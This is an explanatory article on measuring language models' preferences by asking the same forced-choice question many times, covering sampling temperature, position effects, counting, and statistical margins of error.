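# Measuring a language model's preferences by asking the same forced-choice question many times

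## What does it mean to measure a language model's preferences?

A language model is a program that continues a text by computing which words are likely to come next. Companies build chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude on such models. To find out what a model favours, researchers often ask it the same short question many times, each time in a new conversation. The question requires exactly one answer, and the researchers record the share of runs in which each answer came up. These shares are called the answer distribution.

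In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to name a tree in one word, eight times each, and 95% of all the answers were "oak". Whether this counts as a preference depends on what "preference" means and on several decisions the researcher made before asking the first question.

### Why the same prompt can give different answers

A language model works with tokens, each of which may be a whole word, part of a word or a single character. Anthropic's *Glossary* gives an average of about 3.5 English characters per token for its Claude models. For any prompt, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text to get probabilities for the next token. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*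 uses the term auto-regressive for such models, which predict each token from the ones before it.

The same prompt can yield different answers because of the random draw. Suppose that after the tree question a model gives "oak" a probability of 0.7 and "maple" 0.2. The model doesn't change between runs, but about seven runs in ten will produce "oak" and two in ten "maple". Counting the answers over many runs gives an estimate of these probabilities, which a single run can't do. This is slightly more complicated for the many current models that write out their reasoning before they answer, because random draws in the reasoning change the text that comes before the answer, and therefore the probability of each answer.

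Temperature is a setting that widens the gaps between the probabilities of likely and unlikely words (below 1) or narrows them (above 1). Neo4j's *GenAI and GraphRAG*, a course glossary from a database company, gives an example with three candidate words. At temperature 1, the probabilities are 66.5% for "spaceman", 24.5% for "toy" and 9% for "friend". "Spaceman" rises to 86.7% at 0.5 and falls to 50.6% at 2. The ranking of the words stays the same, but the share of the most frequent answer, which is the figure a researcher would report, changes by 36 percentage points with the same model and question. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding.

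It also matters which version of a model answers. Developers first train a network to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. This is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. Base models are not very good at answering questions. Given "Name a tree.", one may continue with "Name a flower.", as if completing a worksheet. In post-training, developers train the base model further on example replies and then usually optimise it against ratings, for instance by having people rank alternative replies (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF). The assistants that the public uses are post-trained models, and most studies try to measure their preferences. Parikh tested some base models, but only as raw text completions, and cautioned that part of the difference between a base model and its post-trained version is that the post-trained version has learned to answer at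 all.

### Closed and open questions

A forced-choice question can be closed or open. The closed form lists the options. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) described two states of the world, A and B, asked the model which it would prefer, and told it to reply with only the letter. One option might be "You receive a pet parrot", and another might be that AIs gain the legal right to own property. The open form asks the model to name a member of a category, as in the tree question.

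With closed questions, a researcher can compare any two options, including ones the model would never name unprompted, and can build a full ranking from enough comparisons. An open question reveals only the top of that ranking. If a model asked to pick a tree names oak in every run, the researcher can't tell from the counts whether it would choose maple over elm. The answer may also depend more on how readily a word comes up than on any ranking of trees. But because an open question lists no options, the result can't be due to their order or labels.

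Neither form lets the model say that the choice makes no difference, which may be a reasonable answer. Some researchers do allow it. For example, *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of how the method of asking affects the results, includes a version with two more options, one for equal preference and one for "depends" or cannot decide. When the model is forced to choose, indifference should appear as a roughly even split, but only if a model with no preference spreads its answers evenly. A model that picks option A whenever it has no preference will produce a lopsided count, just as a model with a real preference would. This tendency to pick an option because of its place or label is called a position effect. To correct for it, Mazeika and colleagues present each pair in both orders and pool the counts, so that a model that always answers A comes out at 50%.

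### Stated and revealed preference

A stated preference is what a model says it would choose when asked directly. Mazeika and colleagues' template elicits stated preferences, since the model picks the parrot but doesn't receive one. A revealed preference is one implied by the model's choices within a task or a concrete situation. Economists have long separated the two because people's answers differ from their choices, and the same could easily be true of models.

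Researchers disagree about how concrete a situation must be to reveal a model's preferences. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) gets the stated preference from a direct either-or question and the revealed preference from a similar question set in a specific scenario. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), Wang, Lobanova and colleagues dispute that such scenarios reveal preferences. They argue that a model told it controls a runaway trolley is still considering a hypothetical case, not a choice it could plausibly think it faces. In their own experiments, the model writes its choice between two tasks on the first line of its reply and then has to do the chosen task, such as five or ten temperature conversions. For longer office tasks, they cut the output off at 300 tokens to save money, but the models couldn't have known this when they chose.

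Wang and colleagues compare this design to economic experiments in which people do best by choosing honestly, because they have to live with their choices. The comparison is incomplete because payment gives people a reason to choose honestly only if they care about money, which they do. Having to sort a long list alphabetically gives a model such a reason only if it has something against sorting lists, which is close to what the experiment is meant to test. The design still has some modest value, because the choice has a consequence within the same run and the model is told so in advance. "Revealed preference" in the broad sense covers both this design and the scenario design, so readers may need to check which one a study used.

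### The baseline is a choice

The distribution of a model's answers depends on the setup as well as the model. Researchers therefore fix one default setup, with no persona and no added context, and call the resulting distribution the baseline. They can then change the wording, or swap in a newer version of the model, and see how the distribution changes. Parikh's study uses a common setup, with a fresh conversation for every question, a requested temperature of 1, and no system prompt (standing instructions that a developer can place before the user's first message).

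A model can have more than one default setup. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the Claude website and apps put a system prompt at the start of every conversation, and that updates to this prompt do not apply to the API, the interface through which programmers send requests. Someone who types the tree question into the app and a researcher who sends it through the API with no system prompt are using different setups, and either could fairly call theirs the default.

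Reasoning raises the same difficulty. Parikh's panel included 25 models whose reasoning a user can switch off, and 22 of them gave more conventional answers under the provider's default settings than with reasoning off. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) deals with this openly by using two wordings of its closed question, one that tells the model to give only the letter and one that invites it to reason first.

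Studies differ on which sampling temperature to use. Parikh uses a temperature of 1, as do Wang and colleagues. *Mind the Gap* uses 0, on the grounds that the results are then stable from run to run and reflect "genuine model propensities" rather than sampling noise. That stability is useful, but greedy decoding returns the same answer whether the model gave it a probability of 51% or 99%, so the results show which way a tendency points but not how strong it is.

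Evaluation software presents these decisions as settings. *inspect_ai*, a toolkit from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has separate options for temperature, system message, reasoning effort and number of epochs. An epoch here is one complete repetition of a prompt or set of prompts, not a pass over the training data as in model training. According to UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics*, the toolkit counts every epoch of a prompt as one observation when it tallies how often each answer occurred. Leaving an option blank is also a decision, because the provider's default then applies, and the default for reasoning effort varies by provider and model.

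### Where the method comes from

The idea of learning from repeated comparisons goes back to 1927, when the Chicago psychologist Louis Thurstone published *A Law of Comparative Judgment*. A person who compares the same two weights or handwriting samples on different occasions does not always give the same verdict. Thurstone treated this inconsistency as information about how far apart the two items seem to that person. His law applies first to a single observer who judges every pair many times and is not allowed to answer "equal".

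In the same year Thurstone tried the approach on moral opinion, in *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*. He matched 19 offences, including vagrancy, forgery and homicide, in all 171 possible pairs, and asked 266 students to underline the more serious offence in each, guessing if necessary. He reasoned that if 90% of the judges call crime A worse than crime B, and only 55% call B worse than C, then A and B are further apart in seriousness than B and C are. But each student judged each pair only once, so he treated their judgments as if one observer had repeated them several hundred times, which he admitted was "a weak point in the argument".

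A language model suits the original theory better than the students did, because it can go through the list several hundred times and, in fresh conversations, has no record of its earlier answers. Another of his papers, *Three Psychophysical Laws*, points out that judgments like these have no objective standard of correctness, and that the proportions are only proportions of similar judgments. This also applies to a model, so choosing oak often in the tree question doesn't make oak the right answer.

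Thurstone soon built scales for measuring attitudes, at first towards religion, and fixed-answer questions became a staple of survey research. The percentage for a single model, however, is a share of runs rather than of people, as it would be in a survey. The open-ended question has a separate precedent in category-production norms, for which psychologists asked people to list members of a category and recorded which one each person gave first.

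Researchers now use the method for different purposes. Mazeika and colleagues study values. They had 23 models choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible states of the world, then fitted a statistical model descended from Thurstone's to see whether the choices fit a single scale. Parikh studies uniformity, or how much different models' answers agree when many answers would be acceptable. Researchers also use the method to study AI welfare: whether things can go well or badly for an AI system, and how anyone would find out. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) sent each model three open prompts, 100 times each, including one that asked what it would most like to talk about. They built one room of a virtual environment around the recurring themes, filled three other rooms with coding problems, repetitive chores and disparaging messages, and recorded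 where the models went.

### A regularity in choice and a wish

The data in all these studies are choices, and counts of choices can establish only that the model picks one option far more often than another under a given setup. In the sense that fits such data, a preference is just that regularity. The counts can't show whether the model wants what it picks. Someone who saw only the tallies could not distinguish a loaded die that usually lands on six from a man who orders the same coffee every morning, even though the man presumably wants the coffee and the die has no wants.

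Wang and colleagues define preferences as dispositions to choose one thing over another, which lets them avoid the question of whether AIs are conscious or feel pleasure. Tagliabue and Dung concede that on more demanding views of preference, which may require consciousness or a particular internal structure, their results are not strong evidence that models have preferences at all. Thurstone was just as cautious about human beings. He called whatever happens inside the observer the "discriminal process", a deliberately "non-committal" name, and remarked that readers could think of it as psychical, neural, chemical or electrical, since the law did not depend on it.

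Mazeika and colleagues go further and claim that values emerge in these models "in a meaningful sense". Their argument depends on how consistent many separate choices are with each other, so a single lopsided count, such as the one for oak, could not support it. Even perfect consistency would leave room for doubt, because a price list also ranks its items without contradiction, though it has no values. Inconsistent answers would not prove that a model lacks values either. As Tagliabue and Dung point out about their own measures, a null result may mean only that the test does not suit the system.

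## How is a repeated forced-choice measurement run?

Sending the tree question to a model a hundred times takes a few lines of code. Most of the work is setting the conditions before the first call and deciding how to count replies that aren't simply "oak" or "maple".

### Writing and freezing the prompt

The researcher first writes the exact text of the question and then does not change it. Parikh's open prompt is "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." Nearly all of his other 95 prompts are the same sentence with a different noun. Mazeika and colleagues word their closed question "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and list Option A and Option B below it. Both prompts include an instruction about the form of the answer. Without one, a chat assistant may well reply with a paragraph about several trees, and somebody has to decide which tree it chose.

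Keeping the wording of the prompts the same makes later runs comparable with earlier ones, because any change in the answers can't be due to a change in the question. Parikh kept his original 31 prompts unchanged when he added 65 more, so he could compare the answers that 41 models gave in July 2026 with their answers in September and October. The most common answer across the models changed in only two of the 31 categories (gemstone went from sapphire to diamond, and insect from ant to butterfly), and overall the answers changed about as much as chance alone would produce.

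### Setting up each run

The simplest choice is to use no system prompt, but leaving it out of the request doesn't guarantee that the model receives none. Some open models have chat templates that insert a short default system message when the request lacks one, so it is worth checking the text that reaches the model.

Each run then starts a new conversation that contains only the prompt. If a researcher asked the tree question a hundred times in one conversation, the model's context would include its earlier answers. Those answers could make it more likely to repeat "oak" or to switch to "birch", so the hundred answers would no longer be independent draws from the same distribution.

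The token limit caps the length of the reply. Parikh allows 1,024 tokens, far more than a one-word answer needs, but some runs still failed because a reasoning model reached the limit before it answered. These failures may not be random, because the runs in which a model reasons longest are the most likely to hit the limit and could also be the ones in which the choice was close.

The experimenter also needs to set the reasoning mode explicitly, or at least record the default, because reasoning can change both the answers and how consistent they are. Parikh used each provider's default. He began logging token usage, which shows how much a model reasoned, only in late September 2026, so nobody can check how much the models reasoned before answering in his earlier runs.

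### Why temperature 1 is the usual setting

Greedy decoding (temperature 0) gives the same reply in every run only in theory, as Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions can change the total, and a busy server may add the same numbers in a different order from one call to the next. The differences are tiny, but they can change which token is chosen when the top two have almost the same probability.

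Repetition at temperature 0 therefore measures only this computational noise. A hundred replies of "oak" are in effect one observation copied a hundred times. If three of the hundred runs produce "maple", that suggests the two words were nearly tied, not that the model gives "maple" a probability of 3%. Identical replies may mean even less if the provider stores a reply and resends it when the same request comes in. Pinhanez and colleagues tested only open models, partly because commercial services may do this.

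At temperature 1, the software samples from the probabilities the model computed, so each answer's share of the samples estimates its probability. At any other temperature, the shares estimate a sharpened or flattened version of those probabilities. Other settings can distort the estimates even at temperature 1. For example, top-k sampling draws only from the k most likely tokens, so rare answers disappear.

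The effect of temperature depends on the model. Pinhanez and colleagues asked several open models general-knowledge questions with four options, repeating each question ten times at each of three temperatures (0.3, 0.7 and 1). They counted a model as consistent on a question if at least nine of the ten answers agreed. The chat version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters was consistent on 79% of the questions at 0.3 and on 50% at 1. A version with 70 billion parameters was consistent on 98% and 94%. But these questions have correct answers, and a model that has learned the answer will put most of its probability on it. The larger model might be much less consistent when asked which of two things it prefers.

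Mazeika and colleagues tested how temperature affects the preferences they measured. In most of their experiments, they sent each prompt ten times at temperature 1. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, they also varied the temperature and compared the preference means, which are the average scores their statistical model assigns to the outcomes. The means from different temperatures correlated above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. Changing the number of samples per prompt made more difference, particularly for GPT-4o.

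This is good evidence that temperature hardly affects a scale built from many comparisons, but much weaker evidence about its effect on a single question. Each mean draws on the answers to many pairs, and the correlation would stay at 1 even if every score doubled. As in the "spaceman" example, the share of the top answer can change a great deal while the order of the answers stays the same. Temperature therefore matters less to a researcher who wants a ranking than to one who wants to report an exact share.

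### When the provider ignores the setting

All of this assumes that the provider applies the requested temperature, which it often doesn't. Parikh reached his 105 models through OpenRouter, a service that passes each request on to a company hosting the model. When he repeated all the prompts at a requested temperature of 0, 47 models, including every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 on, gave answers as varied as before. Where the setting did work, it could change the result substantially. WizardLM-2, a community-tuned model, went from giving the fifth most unusual answers in the panel to giving the most conventional.

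Parikh inferred all this from the answers. He divided the number of different answers by the number of runs, and counted a provider as complying if this figure fell by at least 0.05 over four runs. The test works poorly for a model whose answers already vary little. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged about 1.2 different answers per category in eight runs at temperature 1, so it would probably have failed the test even if temperature 0 had taken full effect. The evidence is better for GPT-5, which averaged nearly 1.8.

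For many current models, "temperature 0" in a methods section may describe only the setting the researcher requested, not the one the model used. A simple check is to take a question that gets varied answers, ask it repeatedly at temperature 0 and at temperature 1, and see whether the spread changes. If it doesn't, the most common answer is still usable, but its exact share depends on a sampling setting that the researcher didn't choose and doesn't know. Parikh also scored the models on their most common answers alone, which removes much of the effect of sampling spread, and the order of the models stayed much the same.

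### Repeating the question and swapping the options

To repeat an open question, the researcher sends the same prompt again. For a closed question, the researcher must also run both option orders because of position effects, so ten runs of a pair become twenty.

Mazeika and colleagues' 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, and asking about each pair twenty times would take about 2.5 million calls per model, so they ask about only some of the pairs. They start with a random selection, fit a scale to the answers, and then pick more pairs of outcomes that have similar scores and have appeared in few comparisons so far. They fit the scale again after each batch.

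Adaptive sampling concentrates the questions on pairs whose order is least certain. Researchers never ask the model about most pairs, and instead predict its preferences from the fitted scale. That is fine for ranking 500 outcomes, but a researcher making a claim about one particular pair should ask the model about that pair directly.

### Turning replies into counts

For a closed question, the researcher has to translate each letter back into the option it stood for before adding up the answers from the two orders. "A" stands for the parrot in half of the runs and the other outcome in the rest, so a tally of the letters would measure only the position effect.

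Open answers need more cleaning. Parikh's program lowercases each reply, strips punctuation and emoji, and keeps the last word, so "A common color is blue." becomes "blue". It then merges plurals with singulars and uses a list that Parikh reviewed to merge different names for the same thing, such as "t-rex" and "tyrannosaurus". It counts a reply as a failure if it is longer than 15 words, a single letter, or only an acknowledgment.

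The last-word rule would turn "Oak is a lovely tree" into "tree", and it counts "red oak" as "oak". Neither matters much in his data, because only 0.3% of the answers came from replies of more than one word, but the rule could seriously distort the results for a model that gives longer replies. Every merger also makes the answers look more concentrated. Publishing the list of mergers with the raw replies lets readers undo any they disagree with.

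Refusals and malformed replies need to be counted separately. Suppose ten runs produce six As, two Bs and two refusals. Option A then has 60% of all runs but 75% of the valid answers. Researchers can defend reporting either figure as long as they say which one it is. Parikh leaves failures out, which is harmless when 99.5% of 78,708 runs gave a usable answer. Leaving them out would be a poor choice for a question about whose life to save, where a refusal might be the most common reply. Asking again until the model picks an option has the same drawback.

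UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* for its inspect_ai toolkit has separate codes for a refusal, an empty reply and a reply in the wrong format. The distinction is useful because a better parser may recover an answer from a reply in the wrong format, but not from a refusal.

Finally, the researcher saves the raw replies with the date, all the settings, the exact model version and the company that hosted it. The model's name alone isn't enough for someone else to repeat the measurement. Parikh ran the open model Nemotron 3.5 Lightning on his own hardware, with its numbers rounded to 8 bits, and compared it with the same model served through OpenRouter. The two setups gave the same most common answer in only 58 of 96 categories. He doesn't isolate the cause of the difference.

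### Reading the probabilities directly

Sampling indirectly estimates probabilities that the model has already computed. Some providers return these probabilities on request, usually as logarithms ("logprobs"). For a closed question, the researcher makes one call, reads the probabilities of "A" and "B" at the start of the reply, and divides each by their sum. If "A" has a probability of 0.72 and "B" has 0.18, the shares are 80% and 20%.

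One such reading can replace hundreds of runs. With ten runs, an answer's measured share can only change in steps of ten percentage points, and an answer with a probability of 1% has about a 90% chance of never appearing.

The probabilities of all the possible answers can be more useful than the most likely answer alone. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had models grade the quality of texts, and compared using the most likely grade with averaging all the possible grades, weighted by their probabilities. The average agreed better with human raters in 92 of 120 comparisons, partly because the most likely grades of two texts were often tied.

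Open questions are harder because they have no fixed list of answers to look up. If a word like "serendipity" spans several tokens, the researcher also has to multiply the probability of the first token by that of the second given the first, and so on. Parikh read probabilities this way on open models, using about six candidate words per category taken from other models' answers. This let him measure base models that often fail to answer the question at all. But he rescaled the candidates' probabilities to add up to 1, so they don't show how much probability lay outside the list.

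Researchers can't always read token probabilities directly. Some providers don't return them, and others return them only for the few most likely tokens. In those cases, researchers have to sample the model's answers instead.

Reasoning causes a less obvious problem. If a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the probability at the answer position applies only to that particular piece of reasoning. The overall probability is an average over everything the model might have written:

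P(answer) = Σ P(reasoning) × P(answer | reasoning)

Suppose that 60% of a model's reasoning texts lead to A with 99% probability, and the other 40% lead to B with 99% probability. The overall probability of A is about 60%, but a single reading of it will show either 99% or 1%. Wang, Zhang and Choi observed this kind of narrowing. When GPT-4o graded texts one at a time on one of their two test sets, the standard deviation of its grades (rescaled to 0–1) was 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 with it. To recover the full spread, a researcher would have to sample many reasoning texts and average the readings, which would lose most of the computation saved by taking a single reading.

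The first token can also differ from the answer in the full reply. "A" is a word as well as a label, so a reply might begin "A difficult choice, but B." Refusals are a bigger problem. If a reply starts with "I" (as in "I can't choose") with probability 0.90, "A" with 0.06 and "B" with 0.04, dividing A's probability by the sum for the two letters gives 60% for A, even though the model would refuse nine times out of ten. Twenty complete replies would be enough to reveal the refusals, so it makes sense to sample a few even when the probabilities are available.

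### A dispute over unstable output

Each method assumes that the same request gets the same probabilities every time. A critic who re-ran parts of *Utility Engineering* reported online that this assumption failed for GPT-4o-mini. When asked to choose between a sum of money and saving a human life, the model favoured the money by about 60 to 40 in some calls and the life by about 90 to 10 in others. Both the sampled answers and the token probabilities shifted. The model also seemed to get stuck on one distribution for several calls in a row before the other reappeared.

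The research team replied that they hadn't had this problem. They had requested one answer per call at temperature 1, and repeated runs of their experiments had given nearly identical results. On this prompt, OpenAI's web interface gave the life option more than 95%. The team suggested that the problem might come from requesting several answers in a single call, which the critic had sometimes done.

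The reply supports the published results better than it explains the anomaly. The results that the team found stable combine answers to many prompts, so they could stay stable even if answers to a few prompts varied. The critic had also seen the shift between successive calls, not just within a batch. Neither side identified the cause, though the critic suspected that OpenAI's software did its calculations in an order that varied.

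This would do the most harm when the measurement uses a single prompt. A hundred runs sent within one minute might all come from the 60/40 state, and a confidence interval computed from them would not reflect the other state. It is sensible to send separate requests over several hours or days and compare the early answers with the late ones before pooling them.

### Epochs in evaluation software

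Existing evaluation software can run most of this procedure. In UK AISI's inspect_ai, the setting for the number of epochs (repeats of each prompt) also accepts a reducer, a rule for combining a prompt's scores from all epochs into one score. According to UK AISI's *Best Practices for Evaluations*, the toolkit combines each prompt's epochs before calculating statistics across prompts.

That order suits tests with right and wrong answers, where the software's default reducer, the mean, gives the fraction correct. It is a poor fit for preference measurements, because answers such as "oak" and "maple" can't be averaged. Another built-in reducer keeps the most common answer, but it gives the same result for six oaks and four maples as for ten oaks. UK AISI's toolkit also has a frequency() function, which tallies the answers and bypasses the reducer. By default it pools all the prompts, so a study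 with both trees and tools needs to group the results by category.

The default reducer can also hide failures. UK AISI gives refusals and empty replies their own label, but the mean scores that label as zero, the same as a wrong answer. If a prompt has one correct run and one that the scorer couldn't judge, the combined score is 1.0 and the summary reports no unscored prompts. The records of the individual epochs keep the original labels, so a researcher should count refusals from those.

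UK AISI recommends using metadata, the extra notes attached to a run, to store the configuration, the prompt version and the reason the run ended. The answer itself belongs in the score, because the built-in reducers keep only the first epoch's metadata when they combine epochs. If a researcher stored the chosen tree in the metadata, the combined record would contain one answer instead of ten.

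## How many samples are needed, and how is concentration expressed in numbers?

After cleaning the replies, the researcher has a table of counts. Suppose 100 runs of the tree question produce 60 oaks, 30 maples and 10 birches. Counts in this section are illustrative unless the text names a source.

### Modal share, entropy and the effective number of answers

The modal answer is oak, and its modal share is 60 out of 100, or 0.6. Modal share is easy to read, but it ignores how the other answers are distributed. It would be 0.6 whether the other 40 runs all produced "maple" or each produced a different tree.

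Entropy takes every answer into account:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

Here p is the share of each answer. The term −log₂ p is larger for rarer answers: 0.74 bits for oak, 1.74 for maple and 3.32 for birch. Multiplying each term by its answer's share and adding the results gives an entropy of 0.442 + 0.521 + 0.332, or about 1.30 bits. Two equally common answers would have an entropy of exactly 1 bit.

Entropy in bits is hard to picture, so it helps to convert it into an effective number of answers, which is 2 to the power of the entropy. Here that number is about 2.5, so the answers are as spread out as if the model chose evenly among two and a half trees. It would be 2.0 if the other 40 runs had all produced "maple", and 8.6 if they had produced 40 different trees.

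Small samples distort both measures. Measured entropy tends to be too low because rare answers don't appear, and it can't exceed log₂ n bits for n runs. Parikh sampled several open models 20 times per prompt at different stages of training. The base version of one model, Tülu 3, averaged 3.92 bits, close to the 4.32-bit maximum for 20 runs, so its true entropy could be much higher.

Modal share tends to come out too high because the researcher picks the most common answer after seeing the counts. If a model gives "oak" and "maple" with equal probability, the more common answer in ten runs will have a 62% share on average. To avoid this, a researcher can identify the modal answer in one batch of runs and estimate its share from another.

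Counting majorities also inflates the result. The engineering blog of the job site Indeed gives the example of a model that picks the right one of two labels 70% of the time. The majority of three runs is right 78% of the time, which correctly describes a system that takes majority votes but overstates the accuracy of a single reply.

### How temperature changes the shares

Before converting the scores of possible tokens into probabilities, the software divides each score by the temperature T. This is the same as raising each temperature-1 probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1:

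p at temperature T = p^(1/T) / Σ p^(1/T)

At T = 0.5 the power is 2, so 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. Dividing each by their sum, 0.46, gives about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The effective number of answers falls from 2.5 to 1.8. At T = 2 the shares would be 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19.

A modal share therefore means nothing without its temperature, since 78% for oak at 0.5 and 60% at 1 may come from identical models.

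A researcher who knows the temperature can reverse the formula by raising each share to the power T and rescaling. This is exact only if every answer is a single token and the model answers immediately. With longer answers, the software applies the formula to each token separately, and any reasoning before the answer adds more random draws. The conversion also can't recover answers that never appeared. At T = 0.5, for example, birch would have an almost two-in-three chance of never appearing in 20 runs.

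### The margin of error for one share

If the model gives "oak" with a probability of 60%, one batch of 100 runs might contain 55 oaks and the next 66. As long as the runs are independent draws with the same probabilities, the standard error of a share is

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

If a model picks one option in 60 of 100 runs, the standard error of that proportion is 0.049. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, from about 50% to 70%. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many runs.

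This textbook interval works badly for small samples and for shares near 0% or 100%. For 18 oaks in 20 runs, it goes from 77% to 103%. In *Position*, a paper on error bars for model evaluations, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tens of thousands of datasets with known success rates and checked how often each type of interval contained the true rate. With 100 observations, the textbook 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and less often with smaller samples.

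They recommend the Wilson interval, which contains every probability within 1.96 standard errors of the observed share, with the standard error calculated from that probability rather than from the observed share. For 18 in 20, the interval runs from 70% to 97%, and it never exceeds 100%. They also recommend a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all possible shares as equally likely. Both take a line or two of code.

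Another common method is the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the observed answers to see how much the result varies. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, advises against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 observations, because in his simulations they were nearly always too narrow. The problem is clearest when the answers are unanimous. If all 20 answers are "oak", every new sample is also 20 oaks, so the interval has zero width.

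### When every run gives the same answer

The textbook formula also fails when every run gives the same answer. The standard error is then zero, so the interval shrinks to a single point at 100%, even though 20 runs can't establish the probability with certainty. Calculating the lowest true probability that could plausibly produce a unanimous result is more useful.

An answer with probability p appears in all n runs with probability pⁿ. Setting pⁿ to 0.05 and solving for p gives a one-sided 95% lower bound:

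p = 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 identical answers in 20 runs, the bound is about 0.86. For 100 in 100, it is about 0.97. When all n runs give the same answer and n is at least 20, 1 − 3/n is a good approximation of the bound.

In Parikh's census, Claude Fable 5 named gouda as its cheese in all eight runs. By this formula, that result is compatible with a gouda probability as low as 69%. To claim a probability of at least 99%, a researcher would need 299 identical answers.

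An answer that never appears in n samples could still have a probability as high as about 3/n. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) reports drawing at least 16,384 samples per maths problem from every model tested, because a success rate below 1/n will probably be measured as zero. Few preference studies need that many samples, but a study of how often a model makes a rare and alarming choice might.

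### Choosing the number of runs

The number of runs needed depends on the claim. The table gives 95% margins of error for shares near 50%, where they are widest. The figures in the last column apply when each of two versions gets the number of runs in the first column.

| Runs | Margin for one share (points) | Lower bound if all runs agree | Margin for a difference between two shares (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
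| 10 | ±26 | 74% | ±37 |
| 20 | ±20 | 86% | ±28 |
| 50 | ±13 | 94% | ±19 |
| 100 | ±10 | 97% | ±14 |
| 200 | ±7 | 98.5% | ±10 |
| 400 | ±5 | 99.3% | ±7 |
| 1,000 | ±3 | 99.7% | ±4 |

Twenty runs are enough to show that one answer dominates, but not to tell a 60% share from a 75% share. An average over many prompts needs fewer runs per prompt, and Indeed suggests starting with three to five, because after that, adding prompts usually narrows the interval more than adding runs.

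*Lecture Board Readability as an AI-Measurable Predictor of Perceived Teaching Clarity* (2026) reports that when a model scored one image 5,000 times, the average score became stable after about 50 runs. The spread of that average fell roughly as 1/√n, which never levels off, so the point at which it looks stable depends on how much error is acceptable. Fifty runs may be plenty for an average score, but if the share of answers choosing one option is near 50%, they leave it uncertain by 13 points either way.

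A list of 20 answers in one reply can't replace 20 separate calls. As with repeated questions in one conversation, the answers aren't independent, so the list can't show how often the model would give each one on its own. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that GPT-4o gave the same side about 95% of the time when asked for a single flip of a fair coin, but produced heads and tails in equal numbers when asked for a list of two flips.

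Separate calls might also not be independent, for example if a provider resends stored replies. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) checked for this in about 326,000 one-word replies from 165 models. Providers reported reusing stored computation for the prompt in 13.4% of requests, which is harmless because the software still draws a new answer each time. A resent reply should arrive almost instantly. Of the 2,040 cases in which a model gave the same answer every time to a prompt, 14 had unusually fast replies, and none was fast enough to suggest a stored answer.

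### Comparing a second version with the baseline

Suppose a model names birch in 12 of 200 baseline runs, and a new version does so in 48 of 200. The shares are 6% and 24%, a rise of 18 points. The standard error of a difference combines the two separate errors:

√(0.06 × 0.94 / 200 + 0.24 × 0.76 / 200) ≈ 0.035

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of about 7 points, so the 95% interval for the rise is about 11 to 25 points. Zero is well outside this interval, so chance alone is a poor explanation for the rise.

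The interval for the difference between two rates is the better check of whether they differ. Comparing their separate intervals by eye can mislead, as Arawjo warns. For example, if a model gives an answer in 100 of 200 runs and then in 122 of 200, the two intervals overlap, but the interval for the 11-point rise is about 1 to 21 percentage points, which excludes zero.

When a count is very small, it is better to use Newcombe's interval, which builds the margin for the difference from the two Wilson intervals. Parikh asked an open model, OLMo 3.1 32B, to pick a word about 200 times at each stage of its training. The word "serendipity" appeared in none of the base model's 199 valid answers and in 27 of 198 from the version trained on example replies. The textbook formula would treat the zero as having no error. Newcombe's method gives an interval of about 9 to 19 percentage points for the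 rise of nearly 14 points.

These methods apply to one answer at a time. To compare whole distributions, a researcher can use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the entropy of the two distributions' average minus the average of their entropies. In bits, it is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answers in common.

Suppose a new version swaps the shares of oak and maple, from 0.6 and 0.3 to 0.3 and 0.6, and leaves birch at 0.1. The favourite tree changes from oak to maple, but the modal share and the entropy stay the same. The averaged shares are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, with an entropy of 1.37 bits, so the divergence is about 0.07 bits.

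That is a small figure in practice. Bruckner split each model's answers to a prompt into two halves, usually of 15 runs each, and found a median divergence of 0.075 between halves from the same model and 0.489 between halves from different models. Halves from the same model differ only by chance, so 15 runs per version could easily miss a swap of the two favourite trees.

Chance alone always pushes the divergence above zero, so researchers need to know how large it would be if nothing had changed. They can estimate this by pooling the runs from both versions, splitting them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and recalculating the divergence. They repeat the split and calculation a thousand times or more. If few of the shuffled values are as large as the original divergence, the distributions probably differ.

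### When the baseline is near 100%

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a system prompt about forestry makes a model more likely to name oak, and the model already names it in 196 of 200 runs without the prompt. The rate can rise by at most two percentage points, and even if the model names oak in all 200 runs with the prompt, Newcombe's interval for the rise still includes zero. Because of this ceiling effect, the null result is no evidence that the prompt has no effect. A fall from the same baseline could easily be detected, so the baseline would suit a test of whether some other prompt makes oak less common.

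The simplest solution is to run a pilot and choose questions whose baseline leaves room for movement in the expected direction. If the question can't be replaced, expressing shares as log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), helps. A rise from 98% to 99% roughly doubles the odds, from 49:1 to 99:1. Doubling the odds from a baseline of 50% would raise the share to 67%. The first change is 1 percentage point and the second is about 17, but they are about equal on the log-odds scale.

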